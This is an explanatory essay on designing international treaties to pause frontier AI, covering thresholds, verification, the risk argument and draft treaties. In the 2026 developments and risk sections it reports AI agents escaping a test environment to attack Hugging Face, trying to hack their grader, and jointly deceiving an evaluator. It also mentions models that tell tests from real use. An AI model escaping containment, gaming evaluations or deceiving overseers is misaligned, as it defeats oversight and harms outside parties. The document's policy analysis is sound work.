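# Treaties to pause frontier AI: how they are designed, and how treaty expertise and AI risk expertise fit together

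## What a pause treaty is and what its designers need to know

A pause treaty is a binding agreement between states to stop or cap the development of frontier AI for a set time or until the parties meet agreed conditions. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models that exist, or that companies are building, at a given date. As of December 2026, no treaty limiting frontier AI development is in force. There are only a handful of draft texts by researchers, a bill in the US Congress, declarations by groups of states, and a new channel of talks between the United States and China.

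The argument for such a treaty usually starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Supporters fear that some developer will build it before anyone knows how to keep it under control, and that no company or country will hold back alone while its rivals carry on. States have long used treaties to address this kind of problem, with each giving something up on condition that the others do too. But whether superintelligence would escape control is a question about AI, on which treaty lawyers have no special expertise. Designers of a pause treaty therefore have to draw on expertise in both treaties and AI risk, and few people have both.

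### Pauses, bans and slowdowns

People use the word "pause" for several arrangements that differ in whom they bind, what they forbid and what would end them.

A permanent ban has no planned end. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of 23 September 2026 is a clear current example. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that it would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. As a national law, it would not by itself bind other states. A permanent ban can still end, since states can amend treaties and legislatures can repeal laws, but a pause treaty sets out in advance how its limits can loosen or end. It has an expiry date, a relaxation condition that lets the parties loosen the limits once it is met, or a termination condition that ends the treaty.

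A red line forbids one capability or use and leaves the rest of the field unrestricted. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, for example, prohibits lasers built specifically to blind people permanently but lets armies keep laser range-finders. For AI, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asked every country to halt the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

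"Pacing" is a negotiated slowdown. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, popularized the term. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses it to mean developing AI slowly enough for companies to align their models (make them pursue the goals their developers intend) and safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. Training and technical progress continue throughout.

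*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes principles for legislation, including a conditional limit. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds if safety work had not kept up. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds. A conditional limit can use the same test as a pause treaty, but it lets development continue until someone finds a problem, while a pause stops development until someone shows that it can safely resume. When evaluators cannot tell either way, which may be the usual situation, the training run goes ahead only under the conditional limit.

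The last arrangement is the voluntary pledge, which binds one company only for as long as it chooses. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November into January. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents this and the company's other measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Such a pledge doesn't stop a rival from using the six weeks to catch up, which is the main reason people seek a treaty.

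### What a treaty would count

Training sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it responds, by repeatedly adjusting them against large amounts of data. It is long and expensive, and is mostly finished before the model is put to use. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. The same chips can do both, which makes it harder for an inspector to tell from outside whether a data centre is training models or running them.

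Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, regardless of how fast it is done. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers with decimal points. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a treaty would require a developer to report a training run, submit it to monitoring or not start it.

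The annotated text If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives numbers that show how these quantities connect. It accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The draft lets people run small clusters of AI chips without monitoring, up to the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them, running flat out for a year, perform

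$$16 \times 9.9\times10^{14} \times 3.15\times10^{7} \approx 5\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would take the same cluster about 200 years. A limit on the speed of unmonitored hardware therefore limits the size of secret training runs, but only if nobody can quietly link many small clusters together and FLOP remains a fair guide to what a model can do. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get a more capable model out of the same compute, weakens the second assumption every year.

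If Anyone Builds It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A government that doubts any AI could do this might sign the treaty and conclude that it had given up nothing. The draft treaty addresses this with a legal presumption that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is an attempt at superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The word itself has also become harder to use. At President Trump's urging, US documents now use "super intelligence" or "SI" to mean artificial intelligence in general, so in the White House's current usage a treaty to prevent SI would be a treaty to prevent all AI, which is far broader than what Yudkowsky and Soares mean.

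### The risk case, the safety case and the machinery

The risk case for a pause is the argument that continued frontier AI development is dangerous enough to justify international limits. It differs from a safety case, though the phrase "the safety case for a pause" confuses the two. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular AI system or training run is safe enough in a stated setting. It is a reason to let that system or run proceed, and could also be a reason to lift a pause. The term comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where an operator has to make such an argument before running a plant.

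Weakening a risk case does not establish a safety case, or the reverse. Someone can find the risk case unproven and also think that no developer could write a convincing safety case for its next model. The burden of proof in a risk case falls on those who want to stop, while in a safety case it falls on those who want to continue. A risk case also concerns a whole direction of development, including systems that nobody has built, while a safety case concerns one system in one setting. If a company shows that its model is safe to run inside a sealed data centre, it has not shown that a rival's model is safe, or that its own model would be safe on the open internet. A treaty that promises to end "once AI is safe" therefore has to explain how approvals of single systems could establish that AI in general is safe.

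Neither argument covers how to run an agreement. That depends on treaty mechanics, which are scope, limits, verification, decision rules, enforcement, amendment, withdrawal and termination. Verification is how parties gain confidence that the others are keeping the agreement. It includes national technical means, a state's own tools for watching others, such as satellites and signals intelligence. A withdrawal clause lets one party leave, usually after a notice period. The length of that period matters a lot if the departing party plans a breakout, an attempt to reach a forbidden capability before the others can respond.

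If the parties cap the size of training runs, a company may apply four years later to exceed the cap. Whether there is still good reason to have a cap is a question about the risk case. The company's safety case has to show whether this run, under these precautions, is safe enough. The parties also need to know which body decides, by what majority, and what a state may do if it loses the vote. On these procedural questions, an AI researcher has no more authority than anyone else, while a diplomat who has sat through disputes at an inspection agency has quite a lot.

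The people who have done most to argue that frontier AI is dangerous admit that they lack treaty expertise. In its notes, the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty describes its writers as "not well-versed in international law" and its numbers as guesses that need further study. Its annotations also contain a small mistake that any arms control lawyer would quickly fix. They credit the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) with a Board of Governors, but that board belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency, a separate, older organisation with its own statute.

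Another historical error in the annotations affects the treaty's design. The annotations reserve seats on the executive body for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, on the grounds that the NPT would probably have failed at the outset without all five as central partners. But France and China joined the NPT only in 1992, 22 years after it came into force, which suggests that a treaty can start without every major power. A designer who knew this would at least ask whether a pause could begin with a major AI power still outside it. The answer may well be no, because the draft assumes that a single breakout anywhere could be fatal, which was never true of nuclear weapons spreading to one more state.

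Treaty lawyers working alone would make different mistakes. The blinding-laser protocol covers weapons "specifically designed" to blind. That test is normal in arms control and sensible for lasers, but an AI treaty that copied it would miss the central worry, because a developer could produce a superintelligence without intending to. The If Anyone Builds It annotations make this point, which is why their draft also forbids activities that materially advance toward superintelligence. A lawyer who took "training" to mean only the large initial run would also leave out the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that come after it, which the draft includes.

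### From an open letter to the United Nations

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The laboratories did not pause. The letter contained no treaty, but draft treaties followed, including one published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025 and a fuller agreement by MIRI's technical governance team.

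Amodei thinks the 2023 letter made little sense at the time, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra months. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show the behaviours that worry people, and Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This argument has some merit, but next year's models will presumably be more instructive still, so the argument alone can't determine when to stop waiting and pause.

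In 2026 the discussion shifted from laboratories' intentions to their results. In June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement. Over the summer, AI agents broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. On 12 September Amodei published the first pacing essay, citing faster progress and the incident. It sets out three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as compliance can be verified. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers need to pace the frontier.

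Then the UN General Assembly opened. On 21 September, by Aguirre's account, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 states in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council, and Sanders unveiled the bill to ban superintelligence, on which Representative Greg Casar is his partner.

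Company heads and supporters of a ban drifted further apart in the autumn, even as both spoke of slowing down. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei's November essay, which calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits are large and safe development is possible. The essay also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor. Casar replied that slowing down was not enough. Amodei's company had listed its shares eleven days earlier, so readers can discount the essay's optimism, though the same financial interest would have been a reason not to ask for binding rules at all.

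### Where governments stand in December 2026

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the United States and China had just held their first AI dialogue. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the White House announced a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Some have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would trigger the channel's use or what notice each side would give.

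Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to cap any of their nuclear missiles until 1972. A channel for explaining accidents does not limit anything, and setting one up is weak evidence about when limits will follow.

Trump has been blunt about limits on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying at the close of the September summit that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead over China at a year or more and saw no reason to open it up. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

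Xi reportedly said, more mildly and with a somewhat different emphasis, that development should always remain under human control. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that China's foreign ministry also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which is close to the opposite of Trump's position. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes a statement in which the ministry told reporters that it respects the new American name, but the ministry kept writing "artificial intelligence".

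Expectations for November were modest. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover the exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. He had previously raised the possibility of later talks on uncontrollable AI agents and on the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

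The only publicly known results of the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November are two spoken announcements. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and Rediff (2026) quotes the key words: "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reported that Bessent ranked this among the main achievements of the trip. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. Bessent's sentence refers to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", so a treaty drafter would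 have to choose between the two scopes. In the terms used above, the agreement is a red line on one use of AI and does not restrict training.

The other announcement came from Trump, who told reporters on 20 November that the two leaders would create "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would hand the race to China. It adds that no details have come out about what the guardrails are or when negotiations would start. One remark is too little to show a change of policy, but it suggests that Trump's September refusal may not be final.

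Britain has proposed something broader and softer. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The first three would be useful to a pause treaty, since a state can hardly verify a limit on activities that nobody has to disclose. But the compact would not itself limit how capable AI systems may become, and neither does the promise of human control in the declaration that Finland and Norway led in September. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

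## The argument for a pause, premise by premise

Whether states should limit frontier AI development depends on the risk case, which supports a pause treaty only if five premises hold:

1. Continued development could soon produce systems able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Methods for making those systems safe will not be ready in time.
3. People would use added time to close that gap.
4. A treaty could deliver the time.
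5. Delay would cost less than the risk it removes.

Opponents of a pause rarely reject all five premises. Amodei more or less accepts the first three, and the complaint that a pause is "infeasible and undesirable" concerns the last two. People who expect AI to change society slowly tend to doubt the first. Evidence that would persuade one of these opponents may not persuade the other.

### Premise 1: dangerous systems could come soon

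Much of the new evidence concerns the speed of AI research, because recursive self-improvement could produce dangerous systems well before past trends would suggest. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic to assess how much AI research there had sped up. They examined data on computing power and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews. METR reported the findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

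According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

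The figure depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no speed-up, and 2.9 would mean Anthropic made nearly three years of progress in one. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up.

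METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, instead of twice the old rate. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, which is awkward for any treaty that limits training compute. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own productivity at up to 12 times normal. METR gave this very little weight because people had answered without much thought, and because the company doesn't speed up as much as one person does, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish.

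Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thinks publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. His reason is fair, but the redactions leave governments relying on METR's judgement for some of the best evidence on premise 1.

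Faster AI research does not necessarily lead to superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models do more research work, that work adds to total research effort, and the effort yields better models. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident about the first stage. They made less difference to the second, because experiments need computing power as well as labour. A shortage of computing power has not stopped the speed-up so far, but it could later. Davidson now expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than before, but still considers an intelligence explosion, in which the loop accelerates until it produces superintelligence, far from inevitable.

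Expert judgements of existing systems have been more reassuring, though they date quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced with the help of over 100 experts, current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. That judgement uses evidence published before December 2025, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A UN scientific panel of 40 experts studied the break-in and found that the agents cooperated over several days to deceive an evaluator and conceal the deception, according to ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that a real system had now brought together three ingredients for loss of control that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the ability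 to pursue it and a setting that allows it.

A break-in at one company is far from a catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, although METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes assessing loss-of-control risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Researchers can test for components of the risk, such as whether a model resists shutdown or copies itself, but those tests don't show that a current system could escape control altogether. Premise 1 is therefore a forecast, and much of the debate about it is over which trends to extend.

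In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think most forecasters have been measuring the wrong tasks. The researchers expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take self-improving AI seriously. But most tests of progress toward self-improving AI use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced.

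METR's later tests partly support them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

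Naam adds, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter pieces of real work than benchmark trends predict, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published equally detailed data. Naam and METR are therefore largely describing different companies, and both could be right.

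These objections are good reasons to expect dangerous systems later than forecasts of the fastest progress imply. But they don't make the chance of an early arrival negligible, and premise 1 is only that such systems *could* come soon.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects. The idea goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which likened AI to electricity and the internet. Slow organisational change does limit harms that depend on someone choosing to adopt AI. It offers less protection against agents that break into organisations that have not adopted them, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

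### What insiders put the risk at

In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In a follow-up quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Hubinger called the risk from current models low and said the worry was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks gave no number but wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior staff tend to be more concerned.

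Some outsiders give higher estimates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads METR's figures as a sign that AI research could become fully automated within a year. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he thinks the result would probably kill everyone.

Such numbers are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases, and two careful people with the same evidence can differ by a factor of ten. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected that some of the messaging was publicity ahead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock market listings. Publicity seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because "We do not yet have a plan" is an odd thing to tell investors. Hubinger was also responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over the danger and denied that the fear was a marketing stunt.

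Hubinger's figure is also an estimate of the total risk over ten years. The case for a treaty depends on how much of that risk a pause would remove, which might be most of it or hardly any.

### Premise 2: safety methods will not be ready

The plainest evidence for this premise comes from people working on alignment. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. Marks leads the company's work on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits 'We Do Not Yet Have A Plan'*, Marks said current techniques can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

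The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains a similar assessment from outside the companies. Researchers still understand little about how models work internally, and current techniques reduce failures, but not enough for many high-stakes settings. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently afterwards, which makes it harder to know whether safety methods are ready.

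But AI could also speed up safety research. Marks describes the industry's tentative plan as building AI that can align its successors better than people can align today's systems. Suppose that without AI's help, dangerous systems would arrive in ten years and adequate safety methods in eight. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, the systems arrive in five years and the methods in four, still in time. If it doubles the speed of capabilities research alone, the systems arrive in five years, three years before the methods. Premise 2 therefore depends on whether AI speeds up one kind of research more than the other.

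Kapoor and colleagues point to AI's weakness at open-ended work, and METR's tests suggest that this might also limit how much AI can help with safety. The models were asked to design evaluations, which is safety work, and produced none that METR's staff could use. Where researchers can score safety work automatically, AI may help as much as it does with coding, but deciding what to test for, or whether an argument for a system's safety is sound, takes judgement. If AI stays poor at open-ended work, superintelligence is probably further off, but AI will also be less help in preparing for it.

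Kapoor and colleagues reply instead that aligning models is only one of many defences. They want resilience, which they consider the most neglected of these, to become central. This includes stronger critical infrastructure and better preparation for new threats, so that society can absorb a failure and recover. The argument is convincing for cyberattacks and fraud, because people can restore systems and repay victims. It is less convincing for loss of control, since recovery would require that somebody could still organise it.

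### Premise 3: people would use the time

Safety researchers have work they could do during a pause. The Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities, and many of the people who would do this work want more time. CBS News reported that more than 1,300 staff at AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Kapoor and colleagues, who do not support a pause, agree that slowing change can provide valuable time.

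Time would also help with the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly, so policymakers have to choose between acting on weak evidence, which can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting while the danger grows. During a pause, researchers could gather the missing evidence about existing models. The pause would not help much with later models, because nobody could study them until they were built.

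That is a serious problem if Marks is right about the industry's plan. A pause on building more capable AI would also stop companies from building the AI that was supposed to align its successors. Researchers could still use the models they had when the pause began, and those might be good enough for alignment work, but nobody has shown that they would be.

A pause on large training runs doesn't require anyone to work on safety. Researchers who can no longer train larger models may look for better algorithms instead, which would make the next generation of models more capable than expected when training resumed. If a two-year pause only halves the pace of capabilities progress, it delays that progress by one year.

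Secrecy would also waste some of the time, because safety teams that can't see each other's results will repeat each other's mistakes. Anthropic had commercial as well as safety reasons for its redactions, and it would still have competitors during a pause.

Of the four premises, premise 3 has the weakest evidence, mostly sincere statements by people who would like more time. A treaty could make it more likely that the time is used well by requiring companies to fund safety research and share the results. A treaty that only banned training would do nothing to ensure this.

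### Premises 4 and 5: what delay is worth

Whether a treaty could provide the time depends on how it works, including whether states can check one another's compliance. Assuming for now that it could, the pause is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the losses from delay.

Let $V$ be the value of everything at stake, $p_0$ the chance of a catastrophe without a pause, $p_1$ the chance with one, and $C$ the cost of the delay. If a catastrophe would destroy all of $V$, the pause pays when

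$$(1-p_1)V - C > (1-p_0)V, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{C}{V} < p_0 - p_1.$$

If a pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 7%, it pays when the delay costs less than 3% of what is at stake. The verdict moves with the inputs:

| Chance without a pause | Chance with a pause | The pause pays if delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 3% |
| 50% | 47% | 3% |
| 30% | 21% | 9% |
| 2% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
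| 10% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 11% | it never pays |

The case for a pause depends only on the difference between the chance of catastrophe with a pause and the chance without one. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain whatever people do has no more reason to want a pause than someone who thinks it is nearly impossible. An estimate like Hubinger's therefore can't settle the matter without an estimate of how much a pause would reduce the risk, which people publish much less often.

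The losses from a pause are just as uncertain. AI is already used in healthcare, science and education, and a pause would deprive people of the benefits of better models. Suppose the next 50 years are at stake, each equally valuable, and all of that value depends on new AI. A two-year delay then loses 2/50, or 4%, of the value, and the pause in the first row fails. If only half the value depends on new AI, the loss is 2% and the same pause passes. Counting 100 years instead of 50 halves the loss again. People who care mainly about those alive today will therefore see a greater loss from a pause than people who give weight to later generations.

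Kapoor and colleagues' view that institutions change slowly supports the case for a pause on this point, though they do not draw this conclusion. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, a pause at the frontier delays few cures in the short run. Hospitals and companies could spend the two years learning to use the models they already have. But Kapoor and colleagues also warn that delay can become an end in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A ten-year pause, instead of a two-year one, would mean a loss of 20% in the first calculation and would not be justified in any row of the table.

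Altman puts more weight on the benefits. He told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI, according to *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward* (Linford, 2026). It is normal to accept harms that people can recover from in exchange for benefits, as most countries do with cars. The reasoning changes when the harm is permanent, because a catastrophe would also end the benefits that justified the risk.

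A leaky treaty changes it again. Suppose there is a chance $q$ that the treaty holds and cuts the risk from 10% to 7%. If it fails, careful developers have stopped while careless ones have carried on, and the risk rises to 12%. The expected reduction, in percentage points, is

$$3q - 2(1-q) = 5q - 2.$$

At $q = 80\%$, the pause is worthwhile if the loss from delay is below 2%. At 50%, the loss must be below 0.5%, and below 40% the pause makes matters worse even if delay causes no loss. Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first concerns this second branch. Someone could therefore accept every estimate of the danger and still vote against a treaty because they think it would be too easy to cheat on.

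### Misuse, loss of control and the secure laboratory

The five premises do not specify the kind of catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists malicious use and loss of control under separate headings, and the difference between the two affects what a treaty can allow.

Two groups of states might agree to ban training runs above a certain size for different reasons. One group fears only misuse. It expects AI to do what its users ask, and expects terrorists, criminals or hostile governments to ask for terrible things. The other fears only loss of control, because it thinks a sufficiently capable system may pursue goals that nobody gave it, even if its users are decent. A year later, one government might ask for an exemption to train a more powerful model in a single laboratory with armed guards, vetted staff, no internet connection and no outside users.

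The first group can agree to exempt the laboratory. These states believe that harm requires both a capable model and a person who wants to misuse it, and the laboratory keeps such people away from the model. They would want good protection against theft, and they would have to trust the government in charge, since otherwise the laboratory is a rival's weapons programme. They could establish that trust by running the laboratory jointly or putting inspectors inside it. The exemption may even be attractive to them if the project produces defences against the misuse they fear.

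The second group can't accept the same argument. Guards and background checks control who can reach the model, but they don't change the model's goals. The missing internet connection helps more, though perhaps not enough. OpenAI described its own test environment as isolated, and its agents still got out and attacked Hugging Face. The laboratory would also be worth building only if people could take something out of the system, such as code, designs or advice, and the system could affect the outside world through any of these.

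One laboratory is enough to cause the catastrophe the second group fears, though these states might still prefer one careful laboratory to ten hurried ones. A secret project would also have fewer outsiders looking for signs of trouble. These states could approve the project only if the government made a safety case showing that its precautions would contain this particular system. A private company that could make an equally good case would deserve the same permission, so a laboratory should not be exempt just because it is secure and belongs to a government.

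If the text didn't mention government projects, both groups could sign the same treaty and not notice their disagreement until the first defence ministry applied. This could arise in talks with China, because Bessent's suggested topics for later talks include both dangers. If one side cares mainly about loss of control and the other mainly about misuse, they could agree on the size of the limit and still disagree about whether it applies to their own governments.

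## Four treaty designs and the assumptions behind them

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty to cap training compute worldwide, the forerunner of today's pause treaties. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), the cap was $10^{21}$ FLOP, and member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. The 16-chip cluster described earlier could use up that much compute in about 18 hours. In a companion paper, Miotti and Wasil proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, the only body that would be allowed to train models above a higher threshold. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across all kinds of cognitive work.) The consortium is a jointly run version of the secure laboratory discussed above and would divide states in the same way.

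A cap on the compute used in a single training run leaves gaps: researchers can keep finding methods that get more out of each FLOP, companies can keep accumulating chips, and the cap treats a harmless large model the same as a dangerous one. Four newer designs close different gaps, and which gaps a design closes depends more on its authors' beliefs about AI than on their beliefs about treaties.

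### A halt that could last decades

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest of the four designs. The draft, by members of MIRI's technical governance team, has fifteen articles.

The United States and China would start as the only members of the draft treaty's Executive Council, which sets policy and appoints the head of a technical body that runs the treaty from day to day. The Executive Council acts by consensus, and either government can also veto the technical body's decisions. Unlike the draft in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, this one reserves no seats for the other permanent members of the UN Security Council. It leaves further seats to negotiation, because a treaty is easier to change when fewer governments have to agree.

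Other states would join without a seat. Their main incentive would be that only members could own large clusters of AI chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign, so it would declare itself bound by the treaty and let inspectors in, an arrangement borrowed from nuclear inspections. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join because they estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by only the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years.

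The treaty limits training, chips and research. It bans training runs above one compute threshold and requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for runs above a lower one. A separate cap covers further training of models that already exist. Governments cannot recall the many existing models that developers have released openly, but they can limit how much people improve them.

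Within 120 days, every cluster bigger than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors can visit. Companies would still own their chips, and people could keep using today's AI services.

The research ban is the most unusual part of the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If a treaty can safely leave at most 16 H100s unmonitored today, that limit falls to about five after a year and to less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues consider this morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they would rather stop the research that reduces the compute needed. The ban covers work towards more capable general AI and work that would defeat the treaty's inspections, with exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

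Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea". They also concede that a government could abuse powers to centralise computing and track researchers, but they think the present course is worse, since it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their own doubt that anyone would control a superintelligence weakens this argument.

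The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they plan for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders could end it early if alignment proved easy. The restrictions would lift only after alignment researchers had had years of success, among other conditions.

No government is ready to sign this, so the paper adds a staged route that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures. The notes to the draft in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies had advised against smaller steps, arguing that the situation was already out of hand. States could also phase in the chip rules, for example by declaring data centres with more than 100,000 chips within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days. But this would give a government planning to cheat more time to hide its smaller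 clusters.

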